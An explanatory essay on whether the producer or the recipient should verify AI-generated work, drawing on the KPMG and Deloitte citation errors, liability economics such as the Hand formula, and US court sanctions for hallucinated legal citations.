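# Who should verify AI output: the producer or the recipient

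## Who are the producer and the recipient, and what can a duty to verify require?

People now use AI systems to help draft legal filings, research papers, consulting reports and computer code, and these systems sometimes introduce errors, such as a source that does not exist, a misquoted judgment or a function that fails on unusual input. Either the producer, who issues the work, or the recipient, who relies on it, could catch the error before it does harm. Courts, scientific journals, audit regulators and software projects each divide this task in their own way, and AI has strained those arrangements by making work easier to produce. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that the labour of writing a plausible paper used to act as a rough filter on bad ones, and that AI has cut this labour without a comparable cut in the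 labour of checking. The errors discussed here are ordinary mistakes; AI systems that deliberately evade their overseers pose a different problem.

### One memo, from tool maker to third parties

In a hypothetical case, a city council asks an independent housing consultant whether licensing landlords would reduce complaints about damp. She uses a chatbot to draft an eight-page memo with 20 citations. Citation 14 names a real journal and a real professor, but the article does not exist. The memo's most useful figure, a 30 per cent fall in complaints, is based on that citation.

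The company that built the chatbot is the tool maker. The consultant who puts her name on the memo is the producer. The council officer who decides which papers go before the housing committee is a gatekeeper, someone between the producer and the recipient who can stop the work. The committee, which will vote based on the memo, is the recipient. The third parties, who may never see the memo, are the landlords who will pay the licence fee, the tenants, and the professor credited with an article she did not write.

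One person can hold two of these roles. The consultant was a recipient when the chatbot returned its draft, because she had to decide whether to rely on a text she had not written. An hour later she sent it out as her own and became the producer. A councillor who copies the 30 per cent figure into a newsletter also becomes a producer. The instruction "the recipient should check" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which hand-over it refers to.

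Something close to this happened after KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, published a report in October 2025 on customer experience and agentic AI, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with some independence. In *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the detection company GPTZero examined the report's 45 citations and traced its contents into trade publications, a Czech newspaper and chatbots' answers. Each publication had received KPMG's claims and then passed them on to its own readers. The correction came partly from third parties who could recognize errors without checking the citations. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the Financial Times that the report misdescribed their use of AI.

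### Four things the duty can mean

Someone who "bears the duty to verify" may have to do the check, disclose something about it, pay for it, or bear the loss if an error remains. People often treat these as one duty because a careful professional working alone does all four.

In the memo example, checking the sources, disclosing AI use, paying for the check and covering any loss could each fall to a different party. The council's officer might open the 20 sources, and the consultant might have to declare her use of AI. A housing charity that funds the study might pay for the officer's hours, and the consultant's insurer might cover the council's loss if the check misses the problem with citation 14.

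A producer can disclose having used AI or having checked its output. "I used a chatbot for the literature section" gives the officer a reason to check certain pages more closely. He may check less closely if told "I opened all 20 sources", so that statement does damage if it is untrue. The officer can't take either disclosure for granted. University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* reports that 61 per cent of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI and 55 per cent had passed off AI-generated material as their own, which makes the resulting errors harder to find and correct.

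The total time spent on checking depends on how many people do it. At six minutes a citation, checking the whole memo takes two hours. If the consultant does it, the memo is checked once, and the council probably pays for that through her fee. If she doesn't and nine committee members each check it themselves, they spend 18 hours looking for the same fault. Ma describes this asymmetry in scientific papers, where the author structures an argument once but every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. An article in TIME describes a similar pattern in offices, where the time one person saves becomes time another spends repairing poor work. For that reason *AI Debt*, a 2026 preprint, calls for measuring AI's benefits across a whole workflow, not just the hours each user saves.

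In a larger firm, the producer is several people. The philosophy paper *AI Workslop* ties responsibility to control, which it divides between managers, who set workloads, deadlines and AI policies, and workers, who choose how carefully to check and how much burden to pass on. A junior analyst with an hour to finish 20 citations has fairly little control.

A report by Deloitte's Australian firm is a real case in which the four meanings do not coincide. Deloitte reviewed the IT system behind automated welfare penalties for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about A$440,000. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) traced errors in the report to the final, clerical stage of the work. The team had a complete source list and draft citations, and used generative AI to complete the citations and format them to a style guide. The tool introduced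 errors into the footnotes and the reference list. Deloitte wrote that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

Someone with no part in the contract did the effective check. Chris Rudge, a researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors and alerted the media, the Associated Press (2025) reported, and only the revised version of the report disclosed the use of generative AI. The department had earlier consented to a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code, but readers could learn nothing about the citations from that consent. The work of checking fell to Rudge and then to Deloitte, which went through the report again. Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22 per cent of the contract. A senator wanted the whole sum back, while the department maintained that the report's substance and recommendations stood.

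The Australian government has since planned separate contract clauses for two of these duties. According to the Oberon Review, one would make contractors fully responsible for their services whether or not they used generative AI, and the other would deal with transparency about that use. A contractor could comply with either clause and still breach the other.

### Verification and review

In October 2025 the firm's chief executive apologised to the department in a letter accepting that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Six weeks earlier the firm had said the AI output was reviewed in accordance with staff training that stressed comparison with source materials. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless "review" can mean much less than opening the sources.

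Review means reading work and judging it. Verification means comparing a claim with something independent of the text, such as the cited source, a test or a record. An officer who reads a memo, finds it sensible and passes it on has reviewed it. If he looks up one of its citations in the journal's index, he has verified one thing about it. The international quality management standard ISO 9000:2015 makes a similar distinction. *Verification*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, uses the standard's definition, which requires objective evidence that something meets specified requirements. ERA's *Review* gives the standard's definition of review as determining whether a thing is suitable, adequate or effective for its objectives.

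*Don't Trust. Verify* (Rochia, 2026), an opinion article on corporate compliance, uses a more demanding definition of verification. It reserves the word for an examination of the process behind an output: its inputs, its assumptions, the alternatives considered, and even what the tool maker's settings prevented the system from producing. By that standard, looking up citation 14 would hardly count. Counting such a check as verification has a practical advantage, because an outsider can look up a source without access to the process. But Rochia has a point that review misses problems, because a reader short of time judges whether a text is plausible, and language models are very good at producing plausible text. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, makes this worse.

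A duty to verify needs to specify what is checked, because checking that a source exists is different from checking that it supports the claim. The KPMG citations show how much the results can differ. GPTZero judged only five of the 45 citations to be accurate references. Of those five, one fully supported its passage, two partly supported it, and two did not support it, one apparently because of a misplaced footnote. Six of the 16 citations that GPTZero classed as hallucinations (content made up by an AI system) had garbled titles, authors or dates but led to a real source that supported the claim. Someone who checked only for existence would have accepted some unsupported claims and rejected some supported ones.

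### Recall and precision

One memo with one false citation is too small a sample to measure how well the officer checks, because he either finds the error or misses it. Suppose he checks ten such memos, containing 200 citations in total, of which ten are false. He flags 12 citations, and eight of them are false. His recall, the share of false citations that he flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. His precision, the share of his flags that are correct, is 8 out of 12, or 67 per cent. Two of the 188 citations he let through are false, which is one in 94, compared with one in 20 before he checked.

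Either precision or recall is easy to raise on its own. An officer who flags all 200 citations has perfect recall and 5 per cent precision. If he flags only the one fake he is certain of, his precision is perfect and his recall is 10 per cent.

GPTZero reports that its citation checker catches 99 in 100 flawed citations (its recall), and says that false alarms are more common because the tool flags anything it cannot verify online. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly flags one sound citation in ten. On the ten memos, it would flag practically all ten false citations and 19 of the 190 sound ones, so about a third of its flags would be correct (its precision). A person would then have 29 sources to open instead of 200. Low precision is tolerable when a second look takes little effort, but low recall is harder to tolerate because nobody rechecks the citations the tool has passed. A consultant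 who promises the council only that she "checked" the memo has not told it the recall or the precision of her check.

### Five kinds of error, and who can see them

False citations are the easiest errors to count, but there are other kinds. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, sorts deficient language model output into five categories in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Here they are with examples from the housing memo.

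| Kind | Meaning | Example in the memo | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fabricated information | Citation 14, an article nobody wrote | The journal's index |
| Omission | Absence of information that belongs there | Silence about a city where complaints rose after licensing | The wider literature, or the consultant's record of what she found and dropped |
| Distortion | Misrepresented meaning, emphasis or implications | A fall in one district, presented as a fall across a city | The cited source |
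| Faulty reasoning | Unsupported or illogical conclusions | Complaints fell after licensing, so licensing caused the fall | Often the text alone |
| Inconsistency | Unjustified conflict within the output or with earlier output | 14 cities on page 2, 12 in the table on page 6 | The text alone, or the earlier output |

A committee member with only the memo can spot the discrepancy between 14 cities and 12, and can object to the inference from sequence to cause. Whether she can spot the hallucination depends on what she already knows. Rudge told the Associated Press that he knew "instantaneously" that one book cited in the Deloitte report was invented, because he had never heard of it and its title seemed to lie outside the supposed author's field. Few readers could have done that. Occasionally a reader can spot a bad citation without such knowledge. KPMG's report supported a passage about a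 Japanese railway's AI agents with a press release that the endnote dated to 2019, years before such agents were on the market.

Distortion usually goes unnoticed until someone opens the source. According to the KPMG report, the Austrian electricity company Verbund was running AI agents that managed household appliances and car charging. The closest match GPTZero could find for the citation was a press release about Verbund's venture capital unit funding a Swedish start-up, which didn't mention AI agents, appliances or electric vehicles. The claim is partly invented as well as distorted, and real errors often fit more than one of the FRC's categories.

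Only the producer of a document can resolve some of its inconsistencies. In its report, KPMG wrote that 55 per cent of chief executives ranked AI as their top investment priority, and credited "KPMG research". A KPMG survey of chief executives published the same month gave 71 per cent for what looks like the same question. GPTZero says there may be an innocent explanation. A reader with both documents can see the mismatch, but only KPMG knows which data the 55 per cent figure came from.

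Omissions are the hardest errors for a recipient to catch, because nothing in the text looks wrong. The FRC gives the example of an imaginary audit firm that uses AI to summarise a client's board minutes. The firm has the tool cite a numbered passage of the minutes for each part of the summary, which makes inventions and distortions quicker to trace. But if the board spent half an hour on a threatened lawsuit and the summary leaves it out, no citation will point to that discussion. In the FRC's example, the auditor must still read the minutes.

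All this seems to favour the producer, provided she did the work and so knows which sources she searched, what she left out and which assumptions she never wrote down. Ma notes that authors increasingly leave an AI system to write prose without first working out the structure of the argument. If the consultant asked the chatbot for sources and never opened them, she knows no more about citation 14 than the committee does. She also can't tell the committee which studies were left out, because she never saw them.

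## Who can check at the lowest cost?

Accident law has long dealt with a similar problem. A driver and a cyclist can each do something to avoid a collision, and when neither does, a court has to decide who bears the loss. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), would put the loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the person who could have prevented the harm at the least expense. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, ranks Calabresi's book as the most important in fifty years on the theory of torts, or civil wrongs. For errors in documents and code, the equivalent is the least-cost checker, the party that can prevent a given loss most cheaply.

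*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) describes an accident that would cost 100 and that the injurer could prevent for 10 or the victim for 20. Only the injurer should act, because the injurer's precaution is cheaper and a second one would add nothing. In an example close to the housing memo, *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa 2007) considers a contract that the drafter can write more clearly or the other side can read more carefully.

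Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the aim is to minimise the cost of care plus the expected loss that remains. In another of Shavell's examples, an accident costing 100 has a 15 per cent chance of happening if the injurer takes no care. Spending 3 cuts the chance to 10 per cent, and spending 6 cuts it to 8 per cent. The total is 15 with no care, 13 after spending 3 and 14 after spending 6. Spending 6 prevents the most accidents, but it is worse than spending 3 because the extra 3 reduces the expected loss by only 2.

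### The Hand formula

Judges make a similar comparison, and the best-known version comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944, men working with the tug *Carroll* in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C*. The barge broke adrift, a tanker's propeller punctured it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody was on board to notice the leak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the injury, P, multiplied by the injury's size, L. He held that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and allowed the owner to recover only two-thirds of the damages from the sinking.

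Feldman and Frost (1998) point out in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules* that Hand applied the formula to the barge's owner, who suffered the harm. Lawyers usually apply it to the party that caused the harm. The tug's side was like a producer who makes a mistake, and the barge's owner was like a recipient who could have caught it in time. Both can fail Hand's test over the same accident, and then the test alone doesn't settle which of them should have acted.

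### What each liability rule leads the two sides to do

In later economic models, the injurer spends x on care and the victim spends y. The probability of an accident, p(x, y), falls as either spends more, and an accident does harm h. The best outcome minimises x + y + p(x, y)h. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) credits *Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown, 1973) with the first proof that several ordinary liability rules lead self-interested people to this outcome if courts set the required level of care ("due care") correctly.

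Shavell's 2002 text illustrates the result with an accident that would cost 100. Care costs the injurer 3 and the victim 2. The chance of an accident is 15 per cent if neither takes care, 12 per cent if only the victim does, 10 per cent if only the injurer does and 6 per cent if both do. The expected total costs, including care, are 15, 14, 13 and 11, so both should take care.

| Rule | What the injurer does | What the victim does | Total cost |
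|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Takes no care, because he never pays | Spends 2 to cut her expected loss from 15 to 12 | 14 |
| Strict liability: the injurer pays for any harm he causes | Spends 3 to cut his expected bill from 15 to 10 | Takes no care, because he compensates her in full | 13 |
| Negligence: the injurer pays only if he took less than due care | Spends 3 to escape an expected bill of 12 | Spends 2 to cut the loss she now bears from 10 to 6 | 11 |
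| Strict liability with a defence of contributory negligence: a careless victim recovers nothing | Spends 3 to cut his expected bill from 12 to 6 | Spends 2 to avoid bearing an expected loss of 10 | 11 |

Adding the contributory negligence defence to the negligence rule also gives 11, as does comparative negligence, under which two careless parties split the loss according to how far each fell short of due care. The split doesn't affect the result in the model, because each side expects the other to take due care and knows that it alone would be at fault if it were careless.

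This is hard for courts, which have to work out what care each side could have taken, what it would have cost, and what effect it would have had. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a law review article on the Hand formula, argues that even small errors in applying the formula substantially distort how much care people take.

Shavell also warns against looking for a single least-cost avoider when both sides should act. Whether both sides should check a memo depends on the costs and benefits of each side's checking.

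### A memo with 40 citations

Suppose a memo like the housing consultant's has 40 citations, two of them false, and goes to five recipients. The producer has her sources to hand and can check them all in an hour and a half, which costs £120 at £80 an hour. She finds 90 per cent of the errors. A recipient has to track down each source, which takes six minutes per citation, so checking all 40 takes four hours and costs £320. He can't access some of the journals and finds 70 per cent of the errors. Each false citation that remains costs each recipient £500. These figures are invented and leave out the cost of false alarms.

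| Who checks | Cost of checking | False citations that survive, on average | Expected loss to the five recipients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | £0 | 2 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| The producer | £120 | 0.2 | £500 | £620 |
| All five recipients | £1,600 | 0.6 | £1,500 | £3,100 |
| The producer and all five recipients | £1,720 | 0.06 | £150 | £1,870 |

The producer can check at by far the lowest cost. Once she has checked, having the recipients check too would prevent another £350 of losses but would cost £1,600.

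The last row assumes that the two checks are independent, so a recipient finds 70 per cent of the errors the producer missed, the same rate as for errors in general. That rate is probably too high, because the errors she missed are likely to be the harder ones. If he finds only 35 per cent of them, the total cost when everyone checks rises from £1,870 to £2,045.

A single recipient can use the same figures to decide whether to check after the producer has. If L is his loss per surviving error, his check saves him 0.2 × 0.7 × L and costs £320, so it is worth doing if L exceeds about £2,290. If he finds only 35 per cent of the errors the producer missed, L has to exceed about £4,570.

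The producer's advantage depends more on her competence than on the number of recipients. Even with one recipient, the total cost is £220 if she checks and £620 if the recipient does. With five recipients, her check alone gives a lower total than the recipients' checks as long as she finds more than about 40 per cent of the errors.

The total falls to £590, slightly less than when the producer checks alone, if a gatekeeper with a recipient's skill and costs checks the memo after her and passes the corrections to all five recipients. This second check costs £320, which is slightly less than it saves across five recipients but more than it would save for one. If the gatekeeper tends to miss the same errors as the producer, and so catches only 35 per cent of those that remain, the total rises to £765, which is more than when the producer checks alone.

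### Why a producer who bears none of the loss does not check

If the producer never pays for errors, checking would cost her £120 and save her nothing, so she doesn't check. Each recipient then faces an expected loss of £1,000, which he can cut to £300 by spending £320. If all five do this, checking and the remaining expected losses total £3,100, five times what the total would have been if she had checked.

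She would start checking if she expected to bear more than about 2.7 per cent of the £4,500 in expected losses that her check prevents. Under strict liability she checks and bears the whole £620, including the £120 cost of the check. Under negligence she spends the same £120 to meet the standard of care, and the recipients bear the remaining £500 of expected loss. At £100 each, it isn't worthwhile for them to check. The total is £620 under either rule, but the recipients would much prefer strict liability.

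A right to compensation may be worth little in practice. Shavell's 2005 survey cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. In one of his examples, spending 1 on care would cut the chance of a loss of 100 from certainty to 1 per cent, but the victim would have to spend 200 to sue. No victim sues, so the injurer takes no care and the loss occurs every time. A recipient who has lost £500 because of a false citation has much the same reason not to sue.

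Customers could in principle make producers take care where the courts can't, by avoiding careless ones. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) shows that this works if customers know each seller's risk. If diners know only the average risk of food poisoning across all restaurants, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to spend more. A council comparing two well-written memos similarly can't easily tell which consultant opened her sources.

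Holding recipients responsible for their own failure to check can also remove the producer's incentive to check. Feldman and Frost analyse accidents that either side can prevent completely. Suppose likewise that either kind of check on the memo finds every error, at the same prices as before. Each recipient could have avoided a £1,000 loss for £320, so he fails Hand's test just as the producer does. If his failure defeats his claim, the producer never has to pay, so she doesn't check. The recipients then spend £1,600 between them to find errors she could have found for £120.

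Feldman and Frost take the remedy from Hirschoff and Calabresi's *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). When both sides could have prevented the loss at a reasonable cost, the side that could have done so more cheaply bears the loss. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa note that a court can get the same result under ordinary negligence law by requiring no care from the party whose precautions would cost more.

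The recipient can look more responsible than he should because he always has the last chance to catch the error. An old tort doctrine, last clear chance, puts responsibility on whoever could last have avoided the accident. Abraham and White (2025) count it among at least half a dozen doctrines for wrongs committed in sequence, and find these doctrines inconsistent with one another. Shavell (1982), in *Torts in Which Victim and Injurer Act Sequentially*, finds that liability rules work in such cases if they lead the second party to act properly when, and only when, the first party has done so. The first party anticipates how the second will respond, so a producer who expects recipients to correct her errors has less reason to take care.

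### When the recipient is the better checker

A producer seldom knows all the ways recipients will use her work. Suppose four of the five recipients want the memo as background reading, but the fifth is a lender who will use it to set the terms of a large loan. A false citation could cost the lender £20,000. Even after the producer has checked the memo, the lender's own check would cost £320 and save an expected £2,800.

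The lender can do better still by checking selectively. Each citation costs £8 to check, and after the producer's check each has a one in 200 chance of being false. The £2,290 threshold therefore applies to each citation separately. The lender should check any citation that would cost it more than that if false, and can skip the rest. If the loan depends on four citations, checking them costs £32. The producer couldn't have chosen those four without knowing about the loan.

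The recipient may also have to check because the producer can't be found or can't pay. Someone who downloads code from an anonymous account has nobody to claim against. A producer with few assets can be found, but may have too little to lose for a check to be worthwhile. Without a check, the two false citations cost her everything she has. With one, she still misses at least one error 19 per cent of the time (if her chances of missing each are independent) and loses everything anyway. The check saves her 81 per cent of her assets on average, so it isn't worth £120 to her if she has less than about £150 to lose. A recipient who suspects that nobody has checked the memo should check it himself if an error would cost him more than about £230, a tenth of the threshold that applies after a competent producer's check.

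Producers sometimes lack the expertise to check what they issue. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, describes a hospital that uses an AI tool because it detects tumours from patterns invisible to doctors, and then asks the doctors to verify its findings. The burden of precaution, B, becomes practically infinite, so Hand's formula excuses the doctor and the errors remain. (Htin would shift more of the burden to the companies that build such systems.)

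In less extreme cases the recipient just has more expertise than the producer, as when a general consultant writes for a specialist agency. Feldman and Frost give an example in which the defendant could avoid an expected loss of $100 by spending $30, or the plaintiff could avoid it by spending $25. Hand's test, applied only to the defendant, leads him to spend the $30. Hirschoff and Calabresi proposed a "reverse Hand" rule, which applies the test to the plaintiff instead and leads her to spend the $25. But when the defendant's precaution is cheaper, this rule can lead the plaintiff to take the more expensive one.

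A producer's lack of expertise does not fully excuse her, because she chose to issue the work. If she had to pay for its errors, she could hire someone who understood it or turn down the job.

Some errors become obvious as soon as someone uses the work. Econlib's *Measurement Costs and Economic Calculation* sets out the economist Yoram Barzel's argument that buyers are often the cheapest inspectors of mass-produced durable goods, because each item is inspected only once, by the person who tries to use it. The seller offers a warranty so that buyers needn't inspect before they pay. This arrangement suits code that crashes the first time it runs, but not a false citation, which a committee can rely on for years without noticing the error. Even where buyers can inspect more cheaply, Maloney (1999), in *A Study in Property Rights*, warns that inspection before purchase isn't necessarily efficient,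 since several buyers may inspect the same goods.

### Cheap drafts and one recipient

In the examples so far, one producer has served several recipients. Faster writing creates the opposite problem, in which one recipient has to check the work of many producers. When a memo took a consultant two weeks to write, a council officer who needed four hours to check it could keep up. If a chatbot cuts the writing to an hour, the consultant can produce several memos a day, but the officer can still check only ten in a 40-hour week. If 50 arrive, he has to leave 40 unchecked or unread. Fifty producers could each check their own memo in an hour and a half, at a total cost of £6,000, whereas the officer would need five weeks to check them all, at a cost of £16,000.

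Even if every producer checks, there may be too many memos. Shavell's 1980 article separates the care people take from their level of activity, meaning how often they do the risky thing. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they drive too much. Suppose a memo is worth £300 to its producer after drafting costs, and benefits nobody else. Under negligence she spends £120 on checking, keeps £180 and issues it, although the errors that survive will cost the five recipients an expected £500. Under strict liability she would have to pay that £500 and would lose £320 overall, so she wouldn't issue it. As drafting gets cheaper, more memos of this kind become worth issuing to their producers under negligence.

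Shavell considers two ways to make a negligence rule limit how often people engage in an activity. A court can demand more care than would otherwise be worthwhile, which makes the activity less attractive, or the state can tax the activity. Strict liability controls the number of memos directly, but it gives recipients who expect compensation no reason to limit how often they rely on those memos. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on care and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss.

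These rules also assume that each side knows which of them can check at lower cost. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that when neither knows, both take too little care, because each side's effort also reduces the other's liability. They recommend either fining breaches of a rule of conduct, whether or not harm follows, or letting whoever takes the precaution recover its cost from the other side.

Fines would help the overloaded officer. Suppose he checks one memo in ten and fines the producer if he finds a false citation. If a memo was drafted with two false citations, his check has a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one if the producer hasn't checked the memo, and about a 14 per cent chance if she has. A fine of about £1,550 would then make her £120 check worthwhile. Checking would cost the officer an average of £32 a memo instead of £320, but fines work only on producers he can identify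 and who can afford to pay.

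## How do courts divide the duty between the filing lawyer, the opponent and the judge?

The lawyer who files a legal brief is its producer, and the judge and the opposing lawyer are recipients who can check it before it does harm. The opposing lawyer has a stronger motive to check than the housing committee had, because finding a mistake in the brief helps her client. US courts put the main duty to verify on the filer. Since 2025 they have increasingly expected the opponent to check as well, and some have denied opponents fees or other relief when they didn't.

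### The lawyer who signs

In US federal trial courts, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a court paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, she believes its legal positions are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. This resembles a negligence standard, since she can breach it without meaning to mislead anyone. Model Rule 3.3, the American Bar Association's rule on candour towards courts, covers statements a lawyer knows to be false. It fits careless errors less well, because a lawyer who never looked up a made-up case doesn't know that it is made up, though she must correct the error once somebody tells her.

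In the first well-known case about AI citations, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response using ChatGPT, which invented several of the decisions he cited. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document. According to Castel (2023) in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, LoDuca read it for flow and grammar but didn't open any of the cited cases.

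Avianca's lawyers told the judge that they couldn't find seven of the decisions. Mata's lawyers stood by them and later submitted what they said were excerpts. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that ChatGPT had also written the excerpts, and that the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. That gives the people who control workloads and research budgets a reason to care about checking. Schwartz had turned to ChatGPT partly because the firm's research subscription gave him little access to federal cases.

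Castel wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had told the truth soon after the airline filed its brief. Later courts seem to agree. In *After the Hallucination* (2026), Adam Feldman reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and found that serious consequences were markedly less common after a prompt admission, although nearly every serious error still led to one. Lawyers who admit errors promptly may also be more careful in other ways, so the admission may not explain the whole difference.

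In *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.* (2025), the California Court of Appeal made it clearer how much checking is enough. Of the 23 case quotations in the plaintiff's opening brief, 21 were fake. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, her lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could invent authorities, although he had run the brief through three other AI models to check it. The court fined him $10,000 and held that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified", whether or not it came from AI. Reading a case takes longer than confirming that it exists, but it also shows whether the case supports the argument.

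Penalties have since risen. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact in briefs by two Tennessee lawyers. It ordered each of them to pay $15,000, and both to cover the other side's full legal fees and double its costs in three appeals. LawNext points out that the court did not find that they had used AI. The lawyers had refused to answer the judges' questions, and both had been in trouble over candour before, so the case shows what the worst offenders can expect, not the usual penalty.

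The judges chose $15,000 partly because the continuing stream of cases showed that smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". A simple calculation supports the larger fine. Suppose that reading every cited case takes a lawyer ten hours, worth $3,000, and removes any risk of a fine. The reading is then worthwhile only if the chance of being fined without it exceeds 60 per cent for a $5,000 fine, or 20 per cent for a $15,000 fine. The stream of cases is weaker evidence, because it could have continued even if fines deterred many lawyers, as long as more lawyers were using AI.

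Several lawyers may put their names to one brief, and out-of-town lawyers often file through local counsel, a lawyer admitted to practise in the court. In a Delaware ruling in November 2026, a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but sanctioned only two of them, at $3,000. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. Sparing him recognises that he had little control over the brief. But if courts regularly spared local counsel because briefs arrived late, local counsel would have less reason to insist on receiving them in time to check them.

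### How many cases there are

In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He wanted to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem in court. The database listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,203 by October, of which 1,264 dated from 2026 (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). By 23 November it listed 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). From May to November it grew by an average of four to five cases a day.

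The rate may be falling. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He largely credits better AI models and tools. Demir is less optimistic and cites research in which newer ChatGPT models did not consistently invent fewer citations. However, the newest model mentioned, GPT-5.1, dates from 2025.

The fourth-quarter figure of 117 cases is too recent to show much. It is about 100 below what the third quarter's pace would have produced. Going by later counts, the database was roughly 170 cases short of the 1,630 or so it should have held by mid-May, and a similar backlog could account for the whole fourth-quarter difference. Late entries are less likely to explain the decline over the first three quarters.

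In 933 of the 2,203 cases (42 per cent), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it didn't support. Checking only that the authority exists would miss this error. The database can't show how many errors nobody noticed. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the visible cases are those in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

### The opponent's duty

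Lawyers used to check an opponent's citations mainly when something looked odd, according to Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee. In ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps*, he says judges now expect more. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a federal court in Texas asked all parties as early as July 2025 to alert it to citation errors.

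Two months later, the court in *Noland* refused to make the plaintiff pay the fees of the defendants, who had won the appeal. One reason was that the defendants' lawyers hadn't alerted the court to the fake quotations and seemed to have learned of them only from its own order. The other was that they had filed no statement of what their work had cost. The missing statement might have been enough on its own, so the decision is weaker authority for a duty to check than some later accounts suggest.

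In November 2025 a Minneapolis court went further in *Nuvola v. Wright*, calling it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked his opponent's citations. It said that lawyers' obligation to answer each other's arguments includes a basic check of the cases. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit was milder in *Dec v. Mullin* (Brennan, 2026). An immigration lawyer had cited two non-existent cases and a made-up quotation, which she said she must have copied from another brief. The court admonished her publicly and added that the government lawyers' failure to notice "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

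A lawyer who has to rebut a case will look it up, and will discover with almost no extra effort if it doesn't exist. She has no such reason to look up a case on a point she accepts. Both sides in *Dec* agreed on the standard of review, the test an appeals court applies to the decision below, and most of the errors concerned that point. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes a similar gap in *Landberg v. City of New York* (2026), an appeal over a fall on a loose brick. The plaintiff's brief cited at least three apparently fictitious cases. New York City's lawyer told the judges that she had concentrated on the part of the brief that concerned the City.

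Checking the remaining citations needn't take long. The *Dec* court noted that lawyers can submit an entire brief to Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two main legal databases, to check its citations. If such a tool finds most fake cases in a few minutes, it is probably worth running on the other side's brief, even though the filer should already have run it. Reading every case cited on undisputed points would be much harder to justify.

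#### The argument over a pet dog

The harshest result for an opponent came in *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, which another California appeals court decided in March 2026. Two former partners disagreed over custody of their dog. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter, and Torres's lawyer replied without noticing. After a hearing, the trial judge asked Torres's side to draft the order. The draft cited the fake cases as real, and the judge adopted it.

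Torres then appealed, arguing that the judge had relied on cases that didn't exist. The appeals court agreed that this was an error but held that Torres had forfeited the right to complain about it, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations. The lawyer was first the recipient of someone else's mistake and became a producer by repeating it, like the councillor who copies the housing memo's 30 per cent figure into a newsletter. Torres bore the loss, although he had presumably neither written nor checked any of the material.

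#### The objection that Rule 11 binds only signers

Rule 11 covers what a lawyer certifies by signing, and the opponent doesn't sign the brief that contains the fake cases. Hoffee and Berman, in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, conclude that the rule doesn't appear to support sanctions against the opponent unless she repeats the fake cases in a signed response. Wilkinson calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. Lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about, but UIC Law Library notes that they have no duty to investigate every filing by the other side.

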